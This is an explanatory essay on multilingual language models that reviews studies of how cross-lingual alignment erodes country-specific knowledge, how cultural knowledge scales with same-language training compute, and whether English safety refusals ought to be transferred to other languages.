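The right number to call in an emergency depends on the country, but the percentage of the human body that is water does not. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested whether making a model's internal representations of different languages more similar makes it worse at questions whose answers depend on the country. They compared the accuracy of the pretrained Gemma 3 12B before and after this alignment in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used two multiple-choice tests: Global MMLU, which covers academic and professional knowledge that should be the same everywhere, and BLEnD, which covers everyday life in particular countries. They removed the country's name from each BLEnD question, so the model had to infer it from the language.

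They tried four ways of aligning the languages:

- Instruction tuning: train on 6,000 English instructions and answers translated into all six languages.
- MidAlign: alternate this training with a loss that makes the hidden states of a sentence and its translation more alike at layer 24 of 48.
- Cross-lingual optimisation (CLO): use a version of DPO that rewards answers in the language of the question over the same answers in another language.
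- English steering: add the average difference between English and non-English hidden states at layer 20 while the model runs.

All four methods improved universal knowledge, measured by Global MMLU, and reduced local knowledge, measured by BLEnD. MidAlign raised Global MMLU accuracy the most, from 58.9% to 61.2%, followed by CLO with a gain of 1.9 points. CLO also lowered BLEnD accuracy the most, by 3.4 points from 47.6%. The other two methods had smaller effects. Instruction tuning gained 0.9 points on Global MMLU and lost 0.7 on BLEnD, and English steering gained 0.3 and lost 0.6.

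As training went on, the models also became more likely to choose answers that fit the United States or Britain. About 40% of the BLEnD questions included such an option.

Han and colleagues calculated a second steering vector, the average difference in activations between questions that name a country and the same questions without it. Adding this vector at layer 28 raised the original model's accuracy on BLEnD from 47.6% to 55.3%, with no loss on Global MMLU. Its BLEnD accuracy in Korean rose from 52.2% to 64.9%. The model evidently knew many of the answers but did not connect a question in Korean with Korea. English steering worked best at layer 20, and at layer 28 the two vectors were almost perpendicular, so they interfered little with each other. Using both gave 55.4% on BLEnD and 59.4% on Global MMLU. Models trained with MidAlign or CLO responded less to steering, and the researchers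 conclude that alignment had permanently removed some of their cultural knowledge.

The size of the loss is hard to attribute to alignment alone. MidAlign and CLO used a learning rate ten times that of instruction tuning, which could explain part of the extra damage. All three training methods also used translated English answers, which would push a model's answers towards English-speaking countries even if its hidden states stayed the same.

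When BLEnD's questions don't name a country, the test also rewards guessing where the user lives. It counts only the answer for Spain as correct in Spanish, and only the answer for Algeria in Arabic. Accuracy was lowest in these two languages, which are spoken in many countries. A model with a perfect score would give many Mexicans and Egyptians the wrong answer, so a small drop on this test isn't always a loss for users.

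The experiment was about ordinary knowledge, not refusals. MPO changes how strongly a model prefers safe answers and might not affect local knowledge, but its tests included no culture-specific questions.

### Cultural knowledge has to be paid for in each language

Restoring knowledge a model already has takes less compute than supplying knowledge it lacks. Takase and Honda compared Japanese scores with training compute, which they define as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Scores on maths and general reasoning in Japanese rose with total compute, whatever the language of the training text, while scores on Japanese culture rose only with the compute used on Japanese text. Both relationships were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute raised scores by about the same number of points.

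Qwen2.5 32B correctly answered 61.2% of difficult academic questions in Japanese, twice as many as Sarashina2.2, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of Japanese. But on one test of Japanese culture, Sarashina scored 52.0% and Qwen 26.8%.

Many developers adapt an existing model to a new language by training it further, to save money. Adapting Llama 3.1 8B to Japanese to make Swallow, for example, raised its score on the same culture test from 30.7% to 58.3%. But the same extra spending on Japanese would have produced about the same gains in a model trained from scratch. Takase and Honda tested only Japanese and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the cost of training in Japanese explained just over half of the variation in culture scores.

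If the same holds elsewhere, English-centred models will keep improving at maths in Hausa without learning much about life in northern Nigeria. This also affects safety, because a stronger tendency to refuse would not stop gpt-oss-20b from describing toxic local products as safe in Hausa if it hasn't learned that they are toxic.

### Equal protection or English definitions of harm?

Zhao and colleagues argue that safety rules are universal. They consider it reasonable to transfer a model's English safety behaviour to other languages because the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta apply to users everywhere. The practical case is also strong, since MPO needed 100 translated requests per language, while Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2, almost all of them in English. Transferring from Bengali or Swahili made Llama worse, so for now English is the best available source.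 Few people anywhere want a chatbot to help with fraud or bomb-making, and without transfer from English, Bengali speakers would have weaker protection until somebody funds a better method.

One objection to extending refusals from English is that the English training data also determines what counts as harm. LionGuard 2 needed categories specific to Singapore, and it performed worse with translated data. Neuwinger and colleagues give every translated request the harm label of its English original, but acknowledge that a local slur or extremist group can make a request more serious than its label indicates. Any model trained on the data would learn these errors.

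Their direct evidence that local details matter is weaker than it looks. When they kept the wording the same, models gave harmful answers about equally often with local and generic details. The two versions failed on different requests, but about 45% of the failures found in only one version occurred with the local details. We would expect a share close to half if changing any detail sometimes changed the answer.

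Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of request. When people in every country agree that something is harmful, English definitions of harm are a convenient reference and do no damage. Countries differ over insults about caste or religion, and even Zhao and colleagues treat respect for different cultural norms as a separate problem that their method doesn't yet address.

MPO's loss can weaken refusals in such cases because it squares the difference between the two gaps, which penalises a language for exceeding the English gap as well as for falling short of it. Suppose a model's gap for a caste insult is 0.9 in Hindi and 0.4 in English, because its English training data contains less about caste. With β at 1, training pushes the Hindi gap down to 0.4, weakening a refusal that was better than the English one. Zhao and colleagues write that a gap above the English one would stay the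 same or grow, but their formula implies that it would shrink. Penalising only gaps that fall short of English would fix this.
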